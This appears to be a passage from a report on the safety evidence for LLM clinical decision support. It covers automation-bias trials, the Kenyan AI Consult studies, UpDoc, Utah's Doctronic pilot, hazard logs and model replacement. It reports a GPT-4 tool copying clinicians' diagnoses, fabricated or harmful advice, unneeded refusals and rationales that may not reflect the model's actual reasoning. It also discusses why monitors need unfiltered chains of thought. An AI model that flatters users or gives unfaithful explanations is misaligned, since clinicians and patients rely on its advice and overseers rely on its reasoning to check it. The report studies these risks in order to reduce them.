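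| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a passage seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians switched to that answer 77% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong. A source can be on the right topic without establishing the answer. For example, a US system might cite the European apixaban label for a 70-year-old with a creatinine clearance of 26 mL/min. The passage is about the right drug and clearly supports 2.5 mg, and a hurried doctor may not notice that the US dose is 5 mg.

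The 35% is based on 23 decisions, and the physicians' own ratings, rather than random assignment, determined which ones counted as supported. A physician who had begun to doubt an answer may have read the passage more generously, in which case the doubt caused both the rating and the switch. The citations did carry useful information, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found support and 65.8% where they did not. Chanda and colleagues had everyone rate every passage before answering, which is more checking than most doctors in a clinic would do. The trial had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations, so it cannot show whether removing them would have reduced the harmful switches.

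### Showing confidence

A warning about a particular answer may work better than general training. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in AI six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The software averaged ratings from three LLMs from different developers to produce the rating for each case.

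Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That gain is about half the loss that planted errors caused in the 2025 trial, although the two trials used different models and are only roughly comparable. The design cannot separate the effects of the two signals. The headline result also combines vignettes with right and wrong advice, so it does not show whether the signals did harm by making physicians distrust sound advice.

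A panel of models is most useful when the models make different errors. If all three receive the invented patient's record without his creatinine result, they will probably agree on 5 mg and the light will be green. The method is better at catching errors in a model's medical reasoning than errors in the data it receives.

### Who answers first, and how long it takes

Whether clinicians see the AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis matters, because a first opinion is hard to set aside. Xu and colleagues found that wrong AI suggestions did more damage when people saw them first. Among physicians, deference rose most with written explanations. The share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's suggestion first. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports the researchers' proposal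 that users commit to a hypothesis before seeing the AI's alternatives. In the same article, Ghassemi, a co-author of the study, says that explanations as well as AI advice can trigger automation bias, which is similar to a warning she gave in 2021.

Everett and colleagues' results favour the opposite order. Clinicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. The model was right most of the time, so deferring to it usually helped. The best order probably depends on how often a system is wrong where a hospital will use it.

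The AI was also less independent when it went second. The customised GPT-4 was supposed to analyse each case separately, but in the second-opinion group it received the clinician's answers along with the vignette. In a sample of 58 cases, its output contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time in that group, compared with 3% when it went first. This is an example of sycophancy in a working product. A vendor could avoid it by running the model without the clinician's answers and showing its output after the clinician has answered.

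None of the trials suggests that an LLM saves much time. With access to GPT-4, doctors spent an average of 46 seconds less on each diagnostic vignette, a difference that could be due to chance, and about two minutes more on each management vignette. At that rate, a doctor who consulted it on management decisions for 20 patients a day would need an extra 40 minutes. These times cover whole cases, so they don't show how long doctors spent checking the model's reasons. The average rationale in the radiology trial was about 190 words long, which takes most of a minute to read, even without checking it.

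### What vignettes leave out

In a vignette trial, the doctor and the model read the same complete, tidy text, usually written around a single diagnosis. In the apixaban case, the danger came from a blood result that the model never received. A vignette trial would reproduce that only if the researchers deliberately withheld information from the model that the doctor could find elsewhere. The errors planted in these trials were errors of judgement or fact, which a knowledgeable reader can detect from the text.

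The error rate in the planted-error trials was also artificial, since half of the recommendations were wrong. A system in use might be wrong once in 50 times, and a doctor who has seen 49 good recommendations may read the next one less carefully than a study volunteer would. But a doctor who uses a product every day may also learn where it tends to fail. A single session of about an hour can't show either effect, or any loss of skill over months of reliance.

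Participants also had far more time than many clinics allow. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes, or more than 12 minutes each, with no patient waiting and no interruptions. A rationale that helps under those conditions may go unread when the doctor has two minutes, and FDA's reasoning about urgent decisions suggests that time pressure itself increases automation bias.

Scores on a marking scheme measure harm only indirectly. A 14-point drop in a diagnostic reasoning score could mean a missed bleed or a slightly untidy list of tests, and a later examination would correct some wrong diagnoses before they hurt anyone. Results from practice can be quite different. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients in Kenyan clinics, found no significant difference in treatment failure with or without an LLM. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a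 systematic review of 4,609 clinical LLM studies that found only 19 randomised trials among those using real-world data. In head-to-head comparisons, LLMs outperformed people less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

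## Evidence from systems in clinical use

Some of the most detailed evidence on LLM decision support in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a supervised internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' work inside the electronic medical record.

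Each time a clinician finishes a field such as the notes, diagnosis or drugs, the software sends the record so far to the model, with instructions and a summary of local guidelines. The model returns a colour, a rationale for the colour and a suggested action. Green shows as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, though they can still leave the decision unchanged. If the model writes the colour before the rationale, the rationale cannot have produced the colour.

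### Error rates with and without AI Consult

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 of the clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to receive the tool. The study included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For those without it, the model ran silently and logged what it would have flagged. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579.

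A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits for errors without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the main study period, from 1 March. The error rates in it are calculated from the paper's relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
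|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The physicians judged the written record rather than the consultation itself. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it. Some of the improvement in history-taking may therefore come from clinicians recording questions they had always asked. Fuller notes are less likely to explain the drop in wrong prescriptions. Pairs of physicians also agreed only modestly better than chance on whether a visit contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29), so the ratings were noisy.

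The tool had little effect until Penda pushed clinicians to use it. At the start, 35 to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, among clinicians with and without the tool. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% lower afterwards. Penda also revised the model's instructions and alert thresholds during that first month, so the early results cover several versions of the tool.

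The physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the final colour for treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red. The colours did separate lower-risk visits from higher-risk ones, but green did not reliably mean that the treatment was correct.

When Penda telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Patients' behaviour may also be a poor guide to the quality of their care, because those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% versus 12.3%).

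OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and employed several of the authors. Most of the other authors worked for Penda. The random assignment and the blinding of the physicians limit how much these interests could have affected the error rates, but OpenAI selected the physicians.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in *Nature Medicine*, was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis, although OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and two authors hold Penda stock options. From April to July 2025, the researchers randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or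 higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585.

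The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a modest benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. There were 33 such events in the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

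Some benefits would not show up within 14 days. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult prompted her to refer an infant with a heart murmur whom she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. This is an example of how the tool can help, but a single case can't establish how often that happens.

A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284 cases. As in the nephrology vignette trial, clinicians often failed to follow good advice. The review covered only red alerts, so it did not measure how often the model wrongly displayed green.

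The trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o throughout, which makes the result easier to interpret. But the researchers describe the result as a benchmark for its time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

### Harmful advice that clinicians followed

An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined this version's use from July to September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations, along with the full text of the model's inputs and outputs.

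Fabricated or inaccurate content was found in 50 responses (3.4%). In one, the model misread "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". Other responses stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the notes did not mention hydration, or flagged as abnormal an oxygen level that was normal at Nairobi's altitude.

Potentially harmful advice was more common than fabrication, appearing in 115 responses (7.8%). The most frequent problems were suggesting unsuitable drugs (54 responses) and omitting a critical possible diagnosis (37). Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result.

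Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared at least partly in the final record. Only about 22% of the helpful advice on existing risks led clinicians to reduce those risks. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

The study's audit suggests a less alarming explanation for part of this gap. In many of the cases with major safety concerns, the model had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. That mistake would appear in the final record even if the clinician changed nothing, whereas helpful advice counted only if the clinician acted on it. The model still failed to catch the mistake in those cases, and its agreement may have reassured the clinician. The study had no group working without the tool, so it cannot show whether patients would have been safer without it.

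Agweyu and colleagues found no other clinical evaluation of an LLM assistant built into a working patient record. Related evidence comes from other kinds of tool. The Kenyan trial's report cites two other randomised trials published in 2026, one of a chatbot for primary care and one of a chatbot for referrals from primary care to specialists. In Nigeria, *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* found that clinicians rated health workers' replies as safer when GPT had helped to write them, but the researchers had not specifically told the raters to look for hallucinations.

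### UpDoc and the claim that no regulated device uses generative AI

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 (K253281), and the company announced on 25 June 2026 that the app uses patient-facing LLMs, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026).

The law firm Steptoe explains that the LLM handles the conversation while a locked algorithm calculates the dose. A clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, or connect a glucose meter. As in the apixaban design described earlier, the main remaining risk is a wrong input, such as a spoken glucose reading of 210 recorded as 110.

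According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the agency relied on software documentation, a risk analysis and usability studies with patients and clinicians, all supplied by UpDoc. The entry under "Clinical Studies" is "Not applicable". FDA also approved a plan that lets the company make six kinds of change without a new submission, including new languages and input methods, as long as the dosing logic stays deterministic and every software test passes. None of the six mentions replacing a language model. The summary never refers to AI or language models, only to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)".

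That omission may explain an apparent contradiction. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". A US health department spokesperson told the outlet that the FDA had not yet authorised a generative AI-enabled device. A month earlier, MedTech Dive had reported more cautiously that *most* authorised AI devices do not incorporate generative AI.

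The September statements are consistent with the clearance if they refer only to the function FDA regulates. FDA cleared UpDoc as a kind of dose calculator, and the calculation does not use generative AI. But the summary lists the conversation service as part of the device, so if the company describes its product accurately, at least one authorised device contains an LLM. FDA has not publicly resolved the discrepancy. In either case, the clearance is not a precedent for letting an LLM choose a treatment.

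### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting an AI system take part in the prescribing decision. In January 2026, the state agreed to relax its rules for 12 months so that the company Doctronic could test automated prescription renewals. The system can issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

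In Utah's pilot of autonomous AI prescription renewal, physician review loosens in stages. Doctors check the first 250 patients' requests before renewal and the next 1,000 after renewal, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The system must also pass complex cases to a clinician.

Results from the first five months came out in May, while doctors were still reviewing every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases to a physician, TechTarget reports. Before the pilot, Doctronic had told Deseret News (2026) that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, which is a different measure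 from physicians' agreement with renewal recommendations.

At 91% agreement, physicians still disagreed with about 6 or 7 renewals per 100 requests. If that rate continued in the second stage, about 65 of the next 1,000 patients would receive a renewal before a doctor objected to it. Many of those objections might be minor. The state reported in the spring that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most.

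The true error rate could be higher or lower than 9%. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and seeing the AI's recommendation may have made them more likely to agree with it. The pilot also has no comparison group to show how often doctors make mistakes on ordinary renewals. The state has begun an independent review, which would be more informative if some of its reviewers decided each case before seeing the AI's answer.

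The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's own update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found vulnerabilities that a malicious user might exploit.

Utah's medical licensing board wanted the pilot suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill, which happens only in the pilot's first stage.

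The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. Without the record, the system may depend on patients to mention a recent blood test or a new drug. If they don't, a physician who reviews the same incomplete information could easily approve the system's mistake.

### What incident reports leave out

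An incident report is filed only if somebody notices a problem and links it to the software. During the 2025 study, Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports from almost 40,000 visits, although the physician panel found treatment errors in about half of the visits it sampled. The two figures measure different things, since most errors do no lasting damage, but the wide gap suggests that incident reports are a poor way to count errors.

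Seven of the 12 reports came from the AI group and five from the group without the tool, too few to compare the groups. Each group had one death. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the silent model had logged several red alerts. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died after the model had recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. The software did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged alerts, so investigators could not tell whether anyone had seen them.

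Korom and colleagues report that AI Consult did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 cases. But in three of them it failed to suggest a safer alternative. In one of those three, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have taken. Counting only active harm leaves out omissions, which made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark.

An investigator needs the exact input, the output and the model version to find out why a system gave bad advice. Penda can view the inputs, alerts and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. The logs contain only a short rationale, not a full chain of thought, because Penda preferred a fast model to a slower reasoning model.

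Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires less detail. Doctronic must report complaints, any harm it learns of, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. The reporting terms do not specifically require the model's reasoning when a patient is harmed, and a random sample will probably miss rare failures.

These gaps also matter for the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring. None of the field studies tested whether the displayed rationale reflected what produced the advice. Testing this after an incident would require the saved input and the model version that gave the advice, and the vendor may have replaced that version.

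## How reasoning tests and training records enter a clinical safety case

Engineers often draw the argument of a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that runs from a top-level claim down to evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) works through an example for frontier AI models. The top-level goal branches into hazardous events, and each event branches into controls during development, deployment and later use. The lowest level contains "solutions", which are references to data or test results.

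The top-level claim for the invented apixaban system might be that it is acceptably safe for suggesting doses to doctors who treat atrial fibrillation in outpatient clinics. The hazard log supplies the hazards and controls. Tests of stated reasoning belong at the bottom of the case, as evidence, and matter most where a control depends on doctors reading the rationale.

### A hazard log for the apixaban system

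The same hazard, a dose chosen without regard to kidney function, can have at least two causes, which need different controls and tests.

| Field | Blood result never reaches the model | Model copies an old dose |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The record query covers only 30 days and misses the creatinine result | The model has the result but copies 2.5 mg from a discharge letter, then cites kidney function in its rationale |
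| Harm | Too high a dose, and possibly a fatal bleed | Too low a dose for many patients, and possibly a stroke |
| Severity | Major | Major |
| Likelihood | 2% of recommendations (invented) | Unknown until someone tests for it |
| Existing control | The doctor notices that the rationale omits kidney function | The doctor reads the rationale, which contains no visible error |
| Added control | Ordinary code blocks the recommendation if it finds no recent creatinine result | Ordinary code applies the label's rule and flags any dose that differs |
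| Evidence | Tests on records with the result removed | Tests that change the creatinine or delete the letter |
| Remaining risk | The result on file is wrong or out of date | The code receives a wrong value, or no written rule covers the case |

The first cause can be put into numbers, all of them invented. Suppose the system makes 10,000 recommendations a year, 2% of them omit kidney function, and doctors catch 80% of those omissions. Then

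omissions that reach patients = recommendations × omission rate × (1 − catch rate) = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 40

If the vendor adds a more persuasive explanation and the catch rate falls to 60%, then 80 omissions reach patients. The model makes no more errors than before, but the same number of omissions reach patients as if its omission rate had doubled to 4%.

Under the US label, creatinine can change the dose only for patients who meet exactly one of the other two criteria, age and weight, so some omissions don't affect the dose. If a quarter do, and doctors catch dangerous omissions as often as harmless ones, 10 of the 40 omissions that reach patients would lead to wrong doses, or 20 of the 80. If doctors catch only half of the 50 omissions that change the dose, 25 patients get the wrong dose.

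Suppose the code check stops 95% of the omissions. Doctors then see only 10 a year, of which 2 reach patients at the higher catch rate and 4 at the lower one. The check prevents far more errors than a better explanation could, and it makes the hospital less dependent on a catch rate that is hard to measure.

### Where each number would come from

| Invented number | Study that could supply it | What exists |
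|---|---|---|
| 2% of recommendations omit kidney function | Run the product on past patients' records and count | Rates for other products and tasks |
| Doctors catch 80% | Plant this omission in a trial under clinic conditions | Vignette trials with other planted errors and more time per case |
| A persuasive explanation cuts this to 60% | Randomise doctors to see the same wrong doses with different explanations | Small, mixed results from other tasks |
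| A quarter of omissions change the dose | Apply the label's rule to the hospital's own records | Any hospital can calculate it |
| Share of wrong doses that injure someone | Follow a very large number of patients | None for an LLM dosing system |

The first number is the easiest to obtain. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports a test on the kind of records a product will handle, and Agweyu and colleagues did something similar with consultations from working clinics. Many researchers stop before this step. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a scoping review, found that only six studies, 20% of those it covered, analysed failures, and only one examined risks to patients.

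Even a direct measurement leaves a wide range. If a tester finds 10 omissions in 500 records, the 95% confidence interval for the omission rate runs from about 1% to 3.6%. At an 80% catch rate, between 20 and about 70 omissions would reach patients each year.

The type of omission also matters. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report on a February 2025 meeting about hallucinations, describes SmartGuideline, a product that answers clinicians' questions from British guidelines. In 333 tests it produced no major hallucinations, but in 35 (10.5%) it wrongly replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-4o without the added safeguards produced 6 major hallucinations in 80 tests and no such refusals. The developer later worked to reduce the omissions.

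A doctor can see when the system refuses to answer and look elsewhere, but has no such warning when it omits a blood result. A safety officer should therefore not use the 10.5% figure to estimate how often omissions occur. Finding zero hallucinations in 333 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.9%, or 90 in 10,000 answers.

Participants at the same MHRA workshop pointed out that current risk frameworks do not account for how well users can detect hallucinations. Recording the catch rate on its own line in the log, as above, is one way to address this. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, warn that a generated risk score without recorded assumptions may mislead reviewers. They want each safety item to include its source evidence, assumptions, review status and change history. Here, the entry would be "2%: 10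 omissions in 500 records", followed by the model version and the test date.

### What a reviewer can learn about training

A reviewer who knows how developers trained a model can better guess its weaknesses. But most clinical vendors build on another company's model, and MedTech Dive notes that the vendors and the FDA may not know how that model works.

#### The proposed master file

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper raises a possible remedy, the Foundation Model Device Master File. A model developer would voluntarily send the agency confidential information about its model. With the developer's permission, a company seeking clearance for a device built on that model could then refer to the file. FDA reviewers could read the file without disclosing its contents to the company.

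Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists what the file might contain: architecture, the origin of the training data, supported uses, known limitations and failure modes, health benchmark results, performance in subgroups, safeguards, commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available. The list is only illustrative, but it includes neither the training reward nor the full reasoning text. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

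Developers may see little reason to take part. According to the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA's question on the subject refers to a "limited incentive to disclose". Innolitics thinks developers could instead publish much of the information in their model cards, which would help them win customers who need FDA clearance.

A hospital would benefit only indirectly, because it could not read the file. A product that meets the four Cures Act criteria is not regulated as a device, so its vendor makes no FDA submission that could refer to the file. Hospitals that buy such products would get no assurance from the file.

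#### Cards, EU records and bought-in software

A model card is a short document on a model's intended use, performance and limitations. System cards are usually longer and describe the safety tests a developer ran before release. Participants in the MHRA workshop on hallucinations suggested that manufacturers use model cards to state hallucination and omission rates and the conditions that make each more likely. Reviewers should record when they read a card, since OpenAI revised medical scores for GPT-6 Astra after publishing them.

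Many model cards also do not list the base models used in a form that others can easily search, according to *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024). If researchers find a fault in a base model, a hospital may not realise that the medical model it bought has the same fault.

EU law lets the AI Office request a developer's record of what a general-purpose model is designed to optimise for, but a clinical vendor or hospital would have to obtain it by contract.

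IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to identify the exact version of a bought-in LLM and review its known faults. However, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* that commercial vendors sometimes do not disclose a precise version identifier. They recommend recording the vendor's version label, the exact dates of use and any announced changes to the system prompt, and keeping transcripts or a sample of representative outputs. For the apixaban system, saved outputs for a few hundred fixed cases would give the manufacturer a baseline that does not depend on the vendor's label.

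No supplier can list all of an LLM's clinical faults, because many appear only in a particular product. The manufacturer can start its own list from failed tests, with entries such as "copies doses from discharge letters", and carry it forward to each new version.

### Why vendors withhold the full reasoning

Vendors commonly withhold model weights, training data composition, reward designs and full chains of thought. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it listed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model among its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning. It wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to follow its policies or please users, but did not want to show users that unfiltered text.

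The commercial motive is easy to understand, since a competitor could train its own models on another company's reasoning. FaithMed, for example, improved its small models by first training them on worked examples from DeepSeek-R1. The monitoring argument also has some merit, because training a chain of thought to look acceptable could remove the signs of trouble that a monitor needs.

If unfiltered reasoning helps the developer monitor a model, it also helps a safety reviewer. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment, a checker found many more answers influenced by misleading text when it could read the chain of thought. A vendor could give a reviewer the full reasoning for an agreed set of test cases under a confidentiality agreement, without showing it to every user. It could also keep the reasoning for a fixed period in case a hospital needs to investigate an incident. Another option is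 an open model that exposes its reasoning, if its clinical performance is good enough.

Even with full access, the reviewer would still need to test faithfulness by altering records.

### What the training objective can predict

The training experiments described earlier suggest where to look first.

| What the training record shows | What to test first |
|---|---|
| Reward only for the final answer | Whether cited sources support the claims, especially when the dose is right |
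| Penalty for length or for each question asked | Whether required facts, such as kidney function, are missing |
| Reward based on users' ratings | Whether the model agrees with a doctor's wrong diagnosis |
| No credit for "I don't know" | What it does when a needed result is absent |
| The same judge for training and evaluation | Whether physicians score the responses as highly |

Using the training record to choose tests is most useful when testing time is limited. A team with 1,000 test cases could run 100 of each kind and use the other 500 to test for the weakness that the record makes most likely. Without the record, the team could run the same tests but would have less reason to favour one kind over another.

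Even an accurate training record cannot replace testing the deployed product. In Murphy and Saenz's simulations, rewarding useful questions improved a model's average result for pain assessment but not for anticoagulant treatment. No one could have predicted both results from the reward alone. MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* similarly notes that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine an LLM's output, especially without safeguards.

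Measures that reduce one risk can create another. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2025) argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that EU device rules lead manufacturers to fix the intended use first and then work forward through the risks. But a doctor's prompt can change how an LLM is used, and fine-tuning can introduce hazards that the original plan did not cover. They propose working backward from users, hazards and trade-offs to the intended use. SmartGuideline's refusals are an example of such a trade-off, though its safeguards worked mainly through retrieval.

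A training record also doesn't cover the rest of the product. The 30-day query that hid the creatinine result is in the hospital's software, so information about the model's reward would not reveal it. The record doesn't show how people will use the system either. Patil and colleagues want separate evidence on how clinicians and patients fare with it, because good offline scores cannot show that it helps them.

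### When the vendor replaces the model

Suppose the developer announces that in 90 days it will retire the model version that the apixaban system uses. The manufacturer then has to decide what to retest, whom to tell and whether a regulator must approve the replacement.

#### Whether a change plan covers it

A predetermined change control plan sets out in advance which changes a manufacturer may make, within what limits, and how it will validate them. Changes inside the plan do not need a full reassessment. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes a workshop on such plans that the agency held in February 2026 as part of its AI Airlock programme. Participants distinguished changes to the foundation model, its settings, the information it receives and the workflow around it. They thought a plan could probably cover small prompt changes but usually not a switch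 to a different version of the foundation model.

In one of the programme's own test cases, NHS England took a broader approach by including foundation model changes in its plan for Safe Summarisation, an LLM tool that summarises patient records. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* gives an upgrade from Claude 3.7 to 4.6 as an example of such a change. The tests used synthetic data, so they show how such a plan could work but not how it performs in live care.

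MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) partly reconciles the two positions. It reports that a model change could be major or minor, depending on whether the new model is from the same family and whether it reasons differently. But a developer can change the training and keep the family name, so the name is weak evidence of similarity, and test results are a better basis for the decision.

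Safe Summarisation's plan links each change to measures the team already monitors, including hallucination rate, completeness and whether the source text supports the output. A change that misses a threshold cannot go ahead, and a person must sign off any change that passes. The team also found that an LLM judge was not sufficient as the only check. The monitored measures do not include faithfulness, but a plan for the apixaban system could add a faithfulness measure by requiring the dose to change correctly in, say, 98% of the records where a tester has altered the creatinine.

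#### What to rerun

The manufacturer should run the old and new versions side by side while both are available, and repeat these tests:

1. Records with creatinine removed or altered, and with old letters added or deleted.
2. Safety-critical cases, several times each, because a dangerous answer may appear in only one run.
3. The code that extracts values and checks the dose, because the new model may format its output differently.
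4. A short trial with planted omissions, if the new rationales read differently. The 80% catch rate applied to the old ones.

A new version can have a lower average error rate than the old one but put different patients at risk. Suppose the old version omits kidney function in 10 of 500 test records and the new version in 9. If the old version handled 8 of those 9 records correctly, the manufacturer has a new failure to investigate, even though the total fell.

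Small increases in the omission rate are also hard to detect. A rise from 2% to 3% would let 20 more omissions a year reach patients if 80% of omissions are caught. A tester using separate samples would need about 3,800 records for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Running both versions on the same records usually reduces the number needed. MHRA warns that a statistically detectable change is not the same as a clinically important one, so the manufacturer should decide how many extra omissions would be unacceptable before choosing the sample size.

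According to Gangopadhyay and colleagues, when software changes, the manufacturer has to work out which hazards, controls and test results the change affects, and whether to add controls or verification. For the apixaban system, both causes in the log would need new evidence.

#### Who has to know

In Great Britain, whether a manufacturer can use a formal change plan depends partly on the device's class. The government published draft regulations in 2026 that provide for these plans, but MHRA notes that the provisions apply only to products overseen by an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body. This excludes class I devices, so manufacturers of the many decision support products in that class would have no formal plan to rely on. A manufacturer with an approved body would need to involve it in a change outside the plan.

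English hospitals also need to know about updates, because DCB0160 makes them responsible for their own hazard logs. The rules on notifying clinicians are less clear. Participants in the MHRA change-control workshop asked for guidance on which updates should trigger an automatic notice, particularly those that affect outputs, performance thresholds, interpretation or workflow. A new model behind a dosing tool could affect all of these, so a short notice to every user seems justified.

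The FDA has not decided how to regulate changes to generative AI-enabled medical devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering options that range from having the manufacturer record a change in its quality system to requiring FDA authorisation before the change is made. For US products that are not regulated as devices, whether the hospital is told about a change depends largely on the contract.

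The harder case is a developer changing a model without telling anyone. Lenz notes that US quality rules call for verification after release when the design changes, but generative AI may drift without a discrete change. In 2024 Innolitics proposed rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes by a cloud provider. It also advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of updates. Hall Render adds audit rights, incident response and contingency planning to the contract terms to review.

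#### Rollback and slow change

If the new version fails after launch, the hospital may need to go back to the old one, move to another AI version or work without AI. Participants in the MHRA workshop warned that working without AI can be unrealistic once staffing and workflows have changed. The hospital also can't go back to the old version if the developer has already retired it. The apixaban system has an easy fallback, a calculator that applies the label's rule, but a tool for open-ended diagnosis does not.

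Ten prompt edits might each pass their tests but together produce a noticeably different product, so workshop participants wanted plans to track the cumulative effect of small changes against fixed measures.

Risk can also rise without any change to the software, because users may check a system less carefully as they come to trust it. MHRA advises against treating human oversight as a fixed control. If the catch rate in the invented example falls from 80% to 70%, 60 omissions a year reach patients instead of 40. Shorter review times or less user feedback could be early signs of this, although doctors may also get faster as they learn the product. Planting a few known errors in a training exercise each year would measure the decline more directly.

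### Published templates and safety cases

Few assurance documents for clinical LLMs are public, and most of those are templates and worked examples. There appears to be no complete published safety case for an LLM that recommends treatment.

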